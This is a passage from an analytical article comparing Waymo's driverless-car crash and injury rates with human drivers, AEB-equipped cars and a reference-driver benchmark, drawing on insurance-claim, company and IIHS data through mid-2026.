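Kusano and colleagues chose NIEON because it represents what people can reasonably expect of a driver. An automated car has to respond to every kind of conflict, and NIEON brakes or swerves no matter which direction the danger comes from. AEB would be a poor benchmark for many of the scenarios. If a car's AEB ignores vehicles crossing from the side, for example, software could match it in those conflicts by doing nothing.

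Like the legal reference driver, NIEON is a stricter test than AEB when the danger is visible early, but not always when it appears suddenly. In the truck example, AEB has 0.64 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking. A system that does this in half a second avoids the collision, while NIEON hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h. Waymo's software may well react as fast as AEB, but the pass rule does not require it to.

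Waymo could fix this by adding a good AEB system to the simulations and requiring its software to avoid every collision that AEB avoids. This would give the test a minimum standard while keeping the advantages of NIEON.

### Insurance claims compared with newer cars

Simulations cannot show how often Waymo's cars crash on real roads. Their crash rate can't be compared with NIEON's either because, as Waymo notes, nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. The closest available comparison with the crash-rate floor uses newer cars.

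Di Lillo and colleagues made that comparison in a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. They counted liability claims, in which other people seek compensation for damage or injury, over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) reports that Swiss Re's figures for human drivers came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. In the table, the expected number of claims for all human drivers comes from Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*. The figures for newer cars and the 95 percent ranges are calculated from the published results, and the ranges don't include uncertainty in the human claim rates.

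| | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| All human-driven cars, same distance | 78 | 26 |
| Newer human-driven cars, same distance | About 64 | About 20 |
| Waymo's reduction compared with all cars | 88% | 92% |
| Waymo's reduction compared with newer cars | 86% (73–94%) | 90% (64–99%) |

The newer cars were from model years 2018 to 2021, when carmakers were fitting AEB to more of their models. The news report *Waymo still doing better than humans at preventing injuries and property damage* describes them as having AEB, lane-keeping assistance and blind spot detection. But a group defined by model year probably includes some cars without AEB, so it only approximates the crash-rate floor.

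How many of the newer cars had AEB makes little difference to the result. AEB prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and by Waymo's estimate those are about a quarter of all crashes. Even if none of the newer cars had AEB, adding it would reduce their crashes by only about an eighth. If their property damage claims fell by as much, the newer cars would still have about 56, compared with Waymo's nine.

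The injury result is less certain because it is based on only two claims, both still open when Waymo announced the study. More claims could also arrive later. If Waymo ended up with five claims, the reduction compared with newer cars would be 75 percent instead of 90.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover more than ten times that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported on 24 September that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The ranges in the table are again calculated.

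| Crashes with any injury | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 15 | 404 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% (36–58%) |
| With pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| With cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| With motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% (63–92%) |

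The reduction is very large at junctions, where AEB has so far helped much less. Only single-vehicle crashes had a larger reduction, at 97 percent. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, partly because they include those in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

This comparison uses all human drivers in those areas, including those in old cars. If newer cars have a fifth fewer injury crashes than that whole group, similar to the difference in the Swiss Re claims, Waymo would still have about 78 percent fewer than they do.

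The human figure also includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Based on a federal estimate, Waymo assumes that police reports miss 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74 percent. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes in which an airbag fired, and it had 82 percent fewer of those.

### Injuries to motorcyclists

Eight injury crashes with motorcyclists are enough to show a reduction, but not to measure it precisely. The correction for unreported crashes may also be too large for these crashes, because a motorcyclist's injuries are often serious enough that the police respond. Without the correction, human drivers would have about 29 such crashes and the reduction would be about 73 percent, with a range of 46 to 88 percent.

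Even the low end of that range is much better than AEB could achieve. AEB is relevant to at most 12 percent of crashes between a car and a motorcycle and prevents about 41 percent of the rear-end ones, so it would prevent only about 5 percent of the total. On this evidence, Waymo clearly meets the crash-rate floor for motorcyclist injuries on city streets.

The total could still hide a problem with cars hitting motorcycles from behind, the type of crash that worries riders most. Waymo's summary does not list those crashes separately. Researchers could count them, because Waymo publishes a list that links each crash to its federal report.

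### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's performance with a different method. They read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted uncertain cases as reportable, which works against Waymo.

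Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The table shows Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
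| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The second row allows a fairly direct comparison with AEB. A car with AEB hits the vehicle ahead about 42 percent less often than the average car of 2022, a ratio of 0.58. Waymo's ratio is below that even at the high end of its interval. Waymo would have had about 22 of these crashes at the human rate and about 13 at the rate for cars with AEB.

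The motorcyclist result is inconclusive by itself because it is compatible with anything from a large reduction to nearly three times the human rate. Across all the companies, the researchers found five reportable crashes between automated cars and motorcyclists, and the automated car was not the striking vehicle or the main contributor in any of them. That is mildly encouraging about rear-end crashes, though five is a very small number.

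### Which cities and roads

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so a comparison with the national average would be unfair. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates from the same counties and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco included Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area.

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's focus on dense, crash-prone streets. Adjusting for those streets is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than Waymo's benchmark and 76 percent fewer than the IIHS benchmark.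 For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent there.

An earlier independent study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Waymo with people driving for Uber in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and the Uber drivers had 15.5. Waymo's figure came from one million miles of driving, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Uber drivers are a good comparison because they do the same work in the same city. But the study counted minor bumps and serious crashes equally, and Waymo's cars have since driven much further.

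The figures exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, so they cannot show how its cars would handle approaching a stationary vehicle at 110 km/h, the situation in which AEB and Ford's BlueCruise are weakest. Waymo's current cities also have little snow.

### Company data and fault

Hawkins reported for The Verge in March 2026 that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, so Waymo cannot leave out the bad ones, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS judged each crash itself, but its study relies on the same mileage data and on crash descriptions written by the companies.

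Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that reports. But this comparison cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

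Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault. This is better for comparing crash rates, because a car that brakes needlessly can cause a crash for which the driver behind is legally at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. The Swiss Re study comes closer to measuring responsibility, since people file liability claims against the party they blame.

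Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. This lowers the injury figures somewhat, but airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes was just as large.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers, a reduction of 95 percent. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time.

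In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in that study's 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33 percent chance of the same result. If Waymo's cars are in fatal crashes half as often as human drivers, distinguishing that difference from luck would take roughly 700 million miles.

Waymo could reach that distance by 2028. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so its cars drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026. But at that pace, a fleet that killed motorcyclists in rear-end crashes at the average American rate would cause about one such death every 80 years.
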